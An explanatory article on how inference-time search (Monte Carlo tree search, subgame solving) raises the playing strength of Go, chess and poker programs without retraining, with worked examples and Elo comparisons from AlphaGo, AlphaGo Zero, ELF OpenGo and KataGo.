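# Inference-time search in game-playing AI as evidence of capability gains without retraining

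## Learned policies, search at the moment of play, and how strength is measured

Inference-time search is computation that a trained program performs when it has to make a decision. The program compares possible continuations before it acts, without changing what it learned in training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero and the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus all work this way. They can also act directly on what they learned, without searching, but they then play far worse. These programs are therefore useful for studying how much a system can improve by computing longer before it acts while its weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network) stay fixed, a question that also applies outside games. In Libratus and Pluribus, a stored strategy takes the place of the weights.

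Whether a system becomes more capable through retraining or through search matters for the risks of advanced AI. Retraining may also change the system's goals, since the same weights hold both its goals and its abilities, but thinking longer can make it more capable without changing its goals. A safety test run with one amount of computation may also understate what the same weights can do with more.

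### Policy, value and a two-move lookahead

A policy is a rule, usually learned, that gives a probability for each available action in a situation. A value estimate predicts the final result from a given situation, for instance on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, built AlphaGo Zero around a single neural network that takes in the board and produces both. They also entered that network in a tournament without lookahead, so that it played the move with the highest probability. A player that chooses each move with one pass through the network, as this one did, is a raw network.

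A game small enough to check by hand shows what search adds. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of five, and whoever removes the last counter wins. Suppose a program has learned a crude policy that favours taking as many counters as possible.

| Program's move | Probability under the policy | Opponent's best reply | Result or value estimate after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
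| Take 3 | 0.60 | Take the last 2 | −1 (loss) |
| Take 2 | 0.30 | Take the last 3 | −1 (loss) |
| Take 1 | 0.10 | Take 1, leaving 3 | +0.6 (estimate) |

The raw network takes three counters and loses on the next turn. If the same program looks two moves ahead, it examines eight sequences, covering each of its own moves and each possible reply. For every move, it assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Taking two or three counters lets the opponent win immediately. Taking one leaves four, and no reply can end the game, so the program uses its value estimates for the resulting positions, for example +0.6 with three counters left, +0.8 with two and +0.9 with one. Even the lowest of these is far better than a loss, so the program takes one counter. This move wins because the program can take all the remaining counters next turn, whatever the opponent does.

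The network is the same with and without search. Its policy still puts 60% on a losing move, and on its own it would lose the next game in the same way. The search used the rules to identify the two bad moves and the value estimate for the rest of the comparison. With nine counters on the table, no two-move sequence reaches the end of the game, so the search would depend entirely on the value estimate to compare moves, and a poor estimate could still lead it to a losing move.

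In principle such a lookahead can go all the way. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, start from the fact that every position in a game like chess or Go has a definite value under perfect play, which a program could find by working backwards from the finished games:

v\*(s) = the final result, if the game ends at s; otherwise the largest −v\*(s′) over all positions s′ that one move can reach.

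The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent. With unlimited computation, a program could therefore play perfectly without any training. The obstacle is the number of possible move sequences, which is about b^d for a game with b legal moves per position and a length of d moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues put b at roughly 35 and d at 80 for chess, and b at 250 and d at 150 for Go, which gives about 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go.

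Learned estimates make the problem manageable because a value estimate lets the search stop early and a policy lets it skip moves that look hopeless. Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* describes the standard method for chess programs, which look about ten moves ahead, estimate the value of the positions there, and work backwards to the present move. If the estimates were perfect, the chosen move would be too. Go programs use a more selective method, Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree by repeated simulation. Because real estimates are imperfect and searches stop early, only experiments can show how much strength a given amount of search adds.

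### What "without retraining" covers

Capability gains without retraining come from giving the same weights more computation per decision, through more thinking time, a larger search tree or more hardware. Jones (2021) tested this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He saved networks at fixed points in training, then varied only the size of the search tree, from 1 to 512 positions.

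AlphaGo Zero also used search during training. It chose every move of its practice games with a search of 1,600 simulations, and the training procedure then adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to those the search had produced. The longer of its two training runs used 29 million such games. Even with search switched off at play, the network's move choices therefore reflect the searches done in training. Switching search off shows how much search adds to a network trained with it, but not how good the network would have been without search in training.

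Search during training can make a large difference even when a program plays without it. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested variants of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of how a game responds to its actions. They scored each variant on a scale where 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is full MuZero. A variant that looked only one step ahead in training and acted without search reached a median of 46.7% across eight tasks. Using deeper search only to compute what the network should learn raised the median to 68.5%. They concluded that planning helps most during learning. However, six of the eight tasks were video games or the control of simulated bodies, so the medians are rather weak evidence about board games.

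The phrase also excludes updates between games. A program that recomputes part of its strategy overnight, after a day of play against strong opponents, has learned something new, so its improvement the next morning is not a gain from search.

Less obviously, anyone who adds a newly trained evaluator to an older policy and measures the improvement is measuring new training along with search. The poker program in *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) works out its strategy during play, but its lookahead usually stops at a fixed depth and relies there on neural networks that estimate what each hand is worth. To train one of these evaluators, the team first solved ten million random poker situations, which would take a single processor core more than 175 years. AlphaGo Zero avoids the problem because one network supplies both the policy and the value estimate.

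### Elo ratings

For board games the usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts their results:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and a draw counts as half a win. Take A at 2,200 and B at 2,000. The exponent is −0.5, 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, and A's expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. Silver and colleagues, rating AlphaGo Zero, equate 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, which fits. (The formula printed in their paper has e in place of 10. That would give 62%, so it looks like a slip.)

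Predicted results depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction, so a rating has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it. For Hex, Jones could fix the scale by setting perfect play to zero, because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine. Go has no such reference point, so the AlphaGo Zero team tied its scale to human play by including the matches of earlier AlphaGo versions against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Without those games the ratings came out unrealistically high, which the team attributed to "self-play bias". This bias could also affect measurements of search, since the two opponents are often the same network at different settings.

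Elo ratings also assume transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should beat C even more often. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors, and they meet equally often, they will end up with equal ratings, and the formula will predict an even contest in games whose outcome is certain. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that ratings still converge in such cases, but to values that depend on who plays whom. Most real games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) cites earlier work that compares them to a spinning top, with many cycles among mid-level players, few among weak ones and even fewer among the strongest.

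Very large rating gaps depend most on the assumption that strength is transitive. A 2,000-point gap means odds of 100,000 to one, and nobody plays enough games to observe that directly. Raters instead infer it through a chain of intermediate opponents, each of whom beats the next one down. The resulting figure fairly summarizes results against players like those in the chain, but a much weaker opponent with an unusual style could still win. Researchers later found such opponents for strong Go programs.

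### Poker: mbb/h, equilibrium and exploitability

Strength in poker has to be measured differently because players hold hidden cards, luck decides many hands, and how much a player wins matters as much as whether they win. Most of the research concerns heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which each player holds two private cards, five public cards are dealt in stages, and a player may bet anything up to all their chips at every stage.

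Researchers state results in mbb/h, thousandths of a big blind per hand. Some papers call a hand a game and write mbb/g. The big blind is a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards, and the other player must bet half as much. Ten mbb/h equals one big blind per 100 hands. A player who folds every hand alternates between losing the big blind and losing half of it, an average loss of 750 mbb/h. According to Moravčík and colleagues, professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/h. With a $100 big blind, that is $5 a hand.

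Luck makes these figures very imprecise. DeepStack won 492 mbb/h from 33 professionals over 44,852 hands, with a 95% margin of error of ±220. A statistical correction for lucky cards changed the estimate to 486 and reduced the margin to ±40.

A win rate describes one pairing of players. To judge a strategy against any opponent, researchers use the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option a third of the time. In two-player zero-sum games such as two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the players alternate seats. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players.

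Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that standard. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as follows:

exploitability of σ = u(σ\*) − u(σ, BR(σ))

Here u(σ\*) is what the player would earn at equilibrium, and BR(σ) is the best response, the opposing strategy that earns the most against σ. If someone playing for $1 a round chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the best response is to play paper every round, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Equilibrium play earns nothing on average and this strategy loses 25 cents a round, so its exploitability is $0.25. Always playing rock has an exploitability of $1. The definition includes the equilibrium payoff because it is not always zero for a given seat. In a shortened form of hold'em that Brown and Sandholm solved, the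 player in the second seat wins about 37 mbb/h at equilibrium.

Head-to-head results can hide exploitability completely. Moravčík and colleagues point out that in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player will break even against someone who nearly always plays rock, even though the rock player is easy to exploit. They found the same thing in poker. Two leading programs, Act1 and Slumbot, finished within 20 mbb/h of each other, yet an attacker designed to find weaknesses won about 1,300 mbb/h more against Slumbot than against Act1. No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, too many for anyone to compute a true best response, so the attacker picks its replies as if no further betting will follow. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability. It won more than 3,000 mbb/h against each of several programs that relied on a strategy computed in advance for a simplified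 game, four times what those programs would have lost by folding every hand.

The same attacker lost by at least 350 mbb/h against DeepStack, which recomputes its strategy at each decision. A better attacker might still find a weakness. DeepStack also differs from the older programs in many ways besides its use of search, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from computing during play. Measuring that requires testing a single stored strategy with and without search. Brown and Sandholm ran comparisons of this kind while developing the methods behind Libratus.

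## AlphaGo in 2016: the networks alone and with tree search

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, was the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. In a 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues rated the full program and versions with parts removed, including one that chose moves directly from the policy network, without search. That version is the natural baseline for measuring what search adds, but part of the difference in ratings comes from training, because the full program also used a second trained network that predicts who will win.

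### The learned parts

AlphaGo's policy network has 13 layers. The team trained it to predict the human's move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. At its most accurate, it predicted 57.0% of expert moves in positions held back from training. The best result from other research groups at the time was 44.4%.

A copy of this network then improved through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. This stage took one day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), compared with about three weeks for learning from human games.

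The value network predicts the winner from a given position. When the team first trained it on complete human games, it memorized the results instead of generalizing to new positions, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the self-play policy play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each. This brought the error to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

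AlphaGo also judged positions by rollouts. In a rollout, the program quickly plays the game to its end and records who won. A separate rollout policy, based on small local patterns of stones, picks the moves for both sides. It predicts only 24.2% of expert moves but takes 2 microseconds to choose a move, while the policy network takes 3 milliseconds.

The final version of AlphaGo took its move suggestions from the human-trained policy, even though the self-play policy was the stronger player. The human-trained policy worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a range of promising moves while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. The self-play policy contributed only the games used to train the value network.

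### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) dates from 2006 and greatly improved computer Go well before neural networks did. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) describes a jump from 14 kyu, an average amateur level, to 5 dan, an advanced amateur level.

The search builds a tree of positions that starts from the current one. For each move a from a position s in the tree, AlphaGo stores the policy network's probability P(s,a), the number of visits so far N(s,a), and the average result of those visits Q(s,a). It then runs many simulations, each with four steps:

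1. **Selection.** Starting at the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a new position to the tree, and the policy network supplies probabilities for the moves there. AlphaGo waited until a move had about 40 visits before doing this, so that its GPUs could keep up.
3. **Evaluation.** It judges the position at the edge of the tree in two ways, with the value network's estimate v and with the result z of one rollout (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). The combined evaluation is V = (1 − λ)v + λz. AlphaGo used λ = 0.5, an equal mix.
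4. **Backup.** Every move along the path gains one visit, and V enters its average.

The score in the selection step is

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network likes and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. When time runs out, the program plays the most visited move. It does not simply take the move with the highest average, because a move with few visits can have a high average by luck.

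Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, and c is 1. All values are from the viewpoint of the player about to move, and the search adds each new position to the tree on its first visit. Four simulations with invented evaluations might go as follows.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed | Value network | Rollout | Evaluation | New average of that move |
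|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 | −1 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.30 | B | +0.2 | +1 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.81 | B | +0.4 | −1 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.32 | B | +0.2 | +1 | +0.60 | +0.30 |

At the start neither move has been visited, so both scores are zero and the search picks A, the move with the higher probability. In the second simulation A scores −0.40 + 0.7 × 1/2 = −0.05, while B, still untried, scores 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.30. From the third simulation on, the search passes through the position after B and continues with a reply by the opponent, which it picks using the same formula with the values counted from the opponent's side.

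B now has three visits and A has one, so a program that stopped here would play B, although its policy gives A more than twice the probability of B. One lost rollout is weak evidence against A, and the formula allows for this by increasing A's bonus while the search visits other moves. If B's average stayed at 0.30, the seventh simulation would return to A.

Older Go programs used a bonus of C · √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)), known as UCT, which contains no learned probability. UCT must try every move once before it can compare them, which takes many simulations when there are some 250 legal moves. AlphaGo's version, known as PUCT, can leave most of them untried. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, calls PUCT the de facto standard and notes that its form seems to come from experiment, not theory. Grill and colleagues later justified it by showing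 that the share of visits each move receives approximates a policy that favours high value estimates while staying close to the network's original probabilities, and that those probabilities have less influence as simulations accumulate. Search thus produces an improved policy for the current position.

### The networks without search

Without any search, the self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained policy. It also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move and was ranked 2 dan amateur on KGS. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported that an earlier network, trained only on human games, won 11% against Pachi at the same number of simulations. A single pass through a well-trained network could therefore beat a very large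 search that relied on weaker knowledge of the game.

A network that plays better alone does not always play better with search. Silver and colleagues tested a wider policy network that averaged its output over the eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, it won 69% of games against the network AlphaGo used, but it won only 5% when both networks guided a search. Each evaluation took 55 milliseconds, compared with 5 for AlphaGo's network, so the search could run it far less often in the same time.

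### Ratings with parts removed

In the main tournament, each program had up to five seconds per move. The team fixed the Elo scale by giving the European champion, Fan Hui, his published rating of 2,908. On this scale, about 230 points correspond to one amateur dan rank.

| Version of AlphaGo | Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed, 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | yes | yes | yes | 3,140 |
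| One machine, 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs | yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| Search without the value network | yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
| Search without rollouts | yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| Search without the policy network | no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| Search with the value network only | no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | yes | no | no | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts only | no | no | yes | 1,457 |

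The versions without the policy network took their move probabilities from a cruder, pattern-based policy. The policy network in the table is the one trained on human games. The strongest commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had ratings of 1,929 and 1,888.

The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Even when its opponents started with four extra stones, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. The distributed version won 77% of games against the single-machine version, and in October 2015 it beat Fan Hui by five games to none in a formal match. Fan Hui won two of five informal games with shorter time limits. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

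### Separating search from the value network

The full single-machine program rates 1,373 points above the policy network alone. Search with the policy network and rollouts, but without the value network, accounts for 899 of those points, and adding the value network accounts for the other 474. Both searching versions had the same time per move and the same number of GPUs, so the 474 points fairly measure what the value network added to an existing search. By this division of the gap, search supplied about two thirds of the improvement.

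The 899 points also come partly from the rollout policy, a learned component that the policy-only player lacks. But the rollout policy is very weak. Search with rollouts and no policy network rated below the raw policy network and lost 78% of the games between them. Most of the 899 points therefore seem to come from combining the policy network with lookahead, since each is much weaker alone.

The gap also depends on which network is the baseline. The self-play policy beat the human-trained one in more than 80% of games, which implies a rating at least 240 points higher. Compared with the self-play policy, the best player its developers had without search, AlphaGo's lead shrinks to at most about 1,130 points. The human-trained network is the right baseline for measuring what search adds to a given set of weights, because the search used that network.

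The raw policy network's rating is also unreliable. It scored 48% against the version that searched without the policy network, although the 560-point gap between their ratings predicts 4%. Against Crazy Stone it scored 8%, as its rating predicts. Its strength evidently depended on the opponent, which a single Elo rating can't show. Direct games still show a large benefit from search: the version with the policy network and rollouts won 96% of its games against the policy network alone. The 95% confidence interval is 79% to 99%, which is compatible with an advantage of 230 Elo points or of 800 or more.

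Other programs without a value network improved by smaller amounts. When Maddison and colleagues added search to their network, it beat the same network without search in 68% of games at 10,000 rollouts per move and 87% at 100,000, gains of roughly 130 and 325 Elo points. Facebook's program Darkforest is an even better test, because its rollouts followed hand-written rules and the policy network was its only learned part. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) reports that Darkforest's strongest network held a rank of 3 dan on KGS by itself and 5 dan with 75,000 rollouts per move. Two ranks are worth about 460 Elo points, measured against human opponents rather than versions of the same program.

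Darkforest's networks were strong at whole-board play but sometimes misjudged local fights, where one missed move can lose a large group of stones. Search corrected many of these errors, but not all, because it considered only the three to five moves the network ranked highest, and the move that would save a group was sometimes not among them.

Tian and Zhu observed that better networks gained less from search. With 5,000 rollouts per move, search won 97% of games against their weakest network playing alone, but 82% against their strongest. The gain does not always shrink as networks improve. AlphaGo Zero later used a far stronger network, and search raised its rating from 3,055 to 5,185. Its search used a learned value estimate instead of rollouts, so the gain probably depends as much on the quality of the evaluation as on the strength of the policy.

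The AlphaGo paper's cleanest evidence comes from varying the hardware while keeping every learned part the same. At two seconds per move on 8 GPUs, AlphaGo rated 2,203 with one search thread (a process that runs simulations) and 2,890 with 40 threads running in parallel. Additional search alone therefore added 687 points, and the 40-thread version won 98% of direct games against the single-thread version. Returns diminished as search increased. Going from one thread to two added 190 points, while going from 16 to 32 added 89. When AlphaGo ran across many machines, going from 176 to 280 GPUs added only 28.

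Even the single-thread version used search, so this test does not measure the gain from adding a little search to a player with none. A player that looked one move ahead and chose the move with the best value estimate would have helped fill that gap, but the tournament did not include one.

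## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: the same network with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, allows a cleaner comparison than the first AlphaGo because a single network is the only learned part of its search. In a tournament at five seconds per move, the network without search rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185, a difference of 2,130 Elo points.

### One network and no rollouts

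The network takes in the stones in the current position and the seven positions before it, along with the colour to move. A shared stack of 79 layers processes this input and feeds two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board and a pass), and the value output is a single number between −1 and +1.

Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games and ran each with the same search. Replacing AlphaGo's older type of layer with residual layers, which add their input back to their output, raised the program's rating by over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one raised it by about another 600, partly because a single network runs faster and so allows more search in the same time.

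The search is a simplified version of the first AlphaGo's Monte Carlo tree search. It picks moves inside the tree with the same kind of formula, but it no longer plays games out to the end. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program immediately adds it to the tree, runs the network on it, and uses the value output as the whole evaluation.

The raw player in the tournament used only the policy output, so some of the 2,130 points must come from using the value output. As in 2016, the tournament included no player with a one-move lookahead, so its results don't show how many.

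### The ratings

Each program had five seconds per move. TPUs are Google's own chips for running neural networks.

| Player | Search | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | yes | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | no | one pass per move | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are the versions that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. It used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games and still used rollouts.

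The raw network is strong. Its rating implies a score of about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 GPUs, and is higher than Fan Hui's 2,908. The first AlphaGo's policy network was rated 1,517 on a scale with the same anchors, so better training had raised the raw network's rating by about 1,500 points in under two years. Search added over 1,500 more.

During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, it could run about 20,000 simulations in five seconds, while the raw player runs the network once. Going from 1 to 20,000 takes a little over 14 doublings, so each doubling added about 150 Elo points on average.

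### Odds of 200,000 to one

Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means odds of 10^(2,130/400), or about 211,000 to one. If games last 150 moves and AlphaGo Zero takes five seconds a move, it would have to play nonstop for two and a half years before the raw network could expect its first win.

The paper prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would make the odds only 205 to one, but the match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master supports base 10. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of the 100 games. Its rating was 327 points higher, which predicts a win rate of 87% with base 10 and 69% with base e. This check is rough because the ratings come from games played at five seconds a move, while the match gave each side two hours a game.

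Even so, the 211,000 is only a rough estimate, because it rests on a chain of intermediate opponents. The largest step in that chain, from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master, is 1,119 points, which implies odds of more than 600 to one. It is hard to measure a gap precisely from results this lopsided. If one player wins all of 100 games, for example, we can be fairly confident that the gap exceeds 600 points, but we can't tell from the games whether it is 700 or 1,700. The rating program then has to rely on its built-in assumptions.

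The Elo model also predicts raw networks' results poorly. The first AlphaGo's policy network played roughly evenly against a version rated 560 points higher, and an error of that size here would change the predicted odds of winning by a factor of 25. The ratings still support the more modest conclusion that search took the same weights from roughly professional level to far beyond any human player.

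### Search as the training target

AlphaGo Zero's training moved the network's probabilities towards those of its own search, and its value estimates towards the results of the practice games. It did this by reducing the following error:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's value estimate, π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's own probability for that move. The last term penalizes large weights θ.

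Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, but the search runs 400 of its 1,600 simulations on A and 1,200 on B. The target is then 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The middle term is 0.99 with the network's original probabilities and falls to its minimum of 0.56 when they match the target. If the network had also estimated a value of +0.2 in a game it went on to lose, the first term would add 1.44. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's and its value estimate towards the game's result. The next search starts from the improved probabilities and produces better ones, which become the new target.

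If the network only learned to imitate the search, the program could keep playing the same kinds of moves, because the search mostly examines moves to which the network already gives high probability. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixed 25% random noise into the move probabilities for the current position during practice games. This made the search try moves it would otherwise have ignored, and it could still reject the bad ones.

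At 150 moves per game, the practice games in the longer training run used about seven trillion simulations, and the raw network learned some of what those simulations found. In *When Search Teaches Style* (2025), some networks learned Go with a search built to favor capturing stones and rescuing threatened ones. Afterwards, these networks proposed such moves without the search, and adding it changed little. The experiment shows that a search's preference can pass into a network's weights. It doesn't show how much of a strong player's lookahead can do so, because the networks had only four blocks of layers and trained on only about 1,300 practice games.

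AlphaGo Zero's results suggest that much of the strength search adds can't be trained into the raw network, at least in a network of this size. In the shorter training run, the program with search passed AlphaGo Lee's level after 36 hours, using 0.4 seconds per move. The raw network from the longer run, with twice as many blocks and 40 days of training, still rated almost 700 points below AlphaGo Lee.

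Some tactics seem especially hard to learn without search. A ladder is a chain of forced moves in which one side chases a group of stones across the board, and a single distant stone can decide whether the chase succeeds. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma et al., 2019) describes an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and reports tests of it on 100 ladder positions. The program never fully mastered them, and raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally reduced its mistakes but did not eliminate them.

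Both players use identical weights, so the 2,130 points are a gain without retraining in the strict sense. But training had prepared the network for search by teaching it a value estimate that the search could use at every new position. The team had also tuned the search settings to get the strongest play from networks of this kind. A network trained for another purpose, with no reliable value estimate, might gain much less.

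The comparison may also be unfair to the raw network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on chess networks, points out that a network which imitates search learns from games played with search. Without search, it makes weaker moves, which lead to positions unlike those it trained on. The paper reports training the network further on games it played against itself without search, with the result of the game as the only reward. A Go network trained this way would probably rate higher than AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which would make the gap smaller.

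### More thinking time in chess and shogi

AlphaZero applies almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network for each game and then played 100-game matches at one minute per move. The opponents in chess and shogi were Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs that relied on human-designed evaluation rules and very fast search.

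| Game | AlphaZero, positions per second | Opponent, positions per second | AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 80,000 | Stockfish, 70 million | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 40,000 | Elmo, 35 million | 90, 2, 8 |

AlphaZero's opponents in chess and shogi each examined 875 times as many positions as it did. In chess, Stockfish could examine about 4.2 billion positions a minute and AlphaZero 4.8 million. AlphaZero still scored 64% in chess, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 91% in shogi, equivalent to about 400. The amount of search alone is therefore a poor guide to strength when two programs use different evaluators. AlphaZero spent far more computation on each position and used its policy to choose which positions to examine.

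The team also varied the thinking time while leaving each program otherwise unchanged. AlphaZero gained more from additional time than Stockfish did in chess or Elmo did in shogi. Strong chess programs draw many of their games, which narrows the gaps between their ratings, so the chess figures probably understate how much the play improved. This experiment does not measure the gain over a raw network, because even 40 milliseconds per move, the reference setting for Stockfish and Elmo, would let AlphaZero examine about 3,200 chess positions.

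Fast search remained effective after this result. Stockfish's developers report that version 18, from 2026, still dominates computer chess and can examine more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

### Doubling the search of a finished Go program

ELF OpenGo shows whether a fully trained Go program still benefits when it already searches a great deal. The program was clearly superhuman: an early version, with 50 seconds or about 80,000 simulations per move, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. (Its developers call the simulations "rollouts", although the program, like AlphaGo Zero, does not play games out to the end.)

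Tian and colleagues had the final model play itself with twice as many simulations on one side, at settings from 800 to 25,600 per move. Doubling the simulations added about 200 Elo points overall, but the results differed greatly by colour. White won 80–90% of games when it had the larger search, while Black won 55–75% when it did. At the highest settings, Black's win rate with the larger search fell to nearly 50%.

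White's results partly reflect the rules. Black moves first, and White receives 7.5 extra points in return. If that is slightly too many, White has an advantage that decides more games as both sides play better, and White would win most games even with equal search. Averaging the two colours cancels this out. A player who wins 85% as White and 65% as Black scores 75% overall, which corresponds to an advantage of about 190 Elo points. At the top of the range, where Black hardly gains, the average benefit is probably nearer 150 Elo points.

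Playing a model against itself may also distort the result, because the side with more simulations searches nearly everything its opponent searches and then goes further, an advantage it would not have against a different player. The team therefore repeated the test with the early version against the final one, and doubling the search still added about 200 points. They concluded that the network's capacity was limiting the program's strength. A perfect network would gain nothing from search, so the steady gain from each doubling shows that the network's own evaluations were still far from perfect.

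### How strong raw Go networks are now

Descriptions of raw Go networks as good amateurs are out of date, though they were accurate in 2015, when Darkforest's raw network held an amateur rank of 3 dan. The best evidence for this comes from KataGo, an open-source program that Wu (2019) introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* and that volunteers have kept training since 2020. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns from games it plays against itself with search.

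*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) estimated the strength of that year's strongest KataGo network on the scale of goratings.org, which rates professional players. The top human was then rated 3,845.

| Simulations per move | Estimated rating | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 2,738 | weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | among the top 500 |
| 512 | 4,500 | over 600 points above the best player |

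By their estimate, the network became superhuman somewhere beyond 128 simulations. The first three doublings of search, from one evaluation to eight, added about 110 points each, while the next six added about 240 each. Doubling a very small search adds less, probably because there are too few simulations to compare moves properly.

The figure of 2,738 is derived from an assumption that ELF OpenGo at 80,000 simulations would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, followed by several program-against-program comparisons. In one of them, the raw network won 27 of 3,200 games against an older KataGo network with search. An error at any step would shift the result, but an independent check agrees fairly well. On the KGS server, a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked among players from Europe's top 100. People on KGS can play the same program many times and learn its weaknesses,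 though they may take these games less seriously than tournament games.

Better networks have since reduced the search needed for superhuman play. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, estimated that a KataGo network from December 2023 reached a rating of 3,951 with only 64 simulations, above the highest any human had achieved, 3,877. They did not rate it without search. If search adds as much to it as to the 2022 network, its rating without search would be around 2,900, which is professional level but far below the best humans.

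In August 2026 KataGo moved its training to transformers, the type of network behind language models. KataGo's website says these are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks, but it rates networks in games with several hundred simulations per move, so the ratings don't show how well the networks play without search. The ratings also can't be compared directly with human ratings. In March 2026 a member of a computer chess forum reported a KataGo network with a rating of 14,156. Blass (2026), in the thread *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, replied that he could not interpret the number without the ratings of the best humans. Raw Go networks have reached professional strength, but these measurements do not show that any of them is stronger than the best human players.

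Search has also remained useful as networks have improved. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) compared how much search changed the probabilities of an early KataGo network and a later, stronger one. On average, search changed the stronger network's probabilities less, but its largest corrections to that network were bigger. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that KataGo networks of very different strength gained a similar number of Elo points from the same increase in search. One serious mistake can lose a game of Go, so search can decide the result even if it corrects only a few moves.

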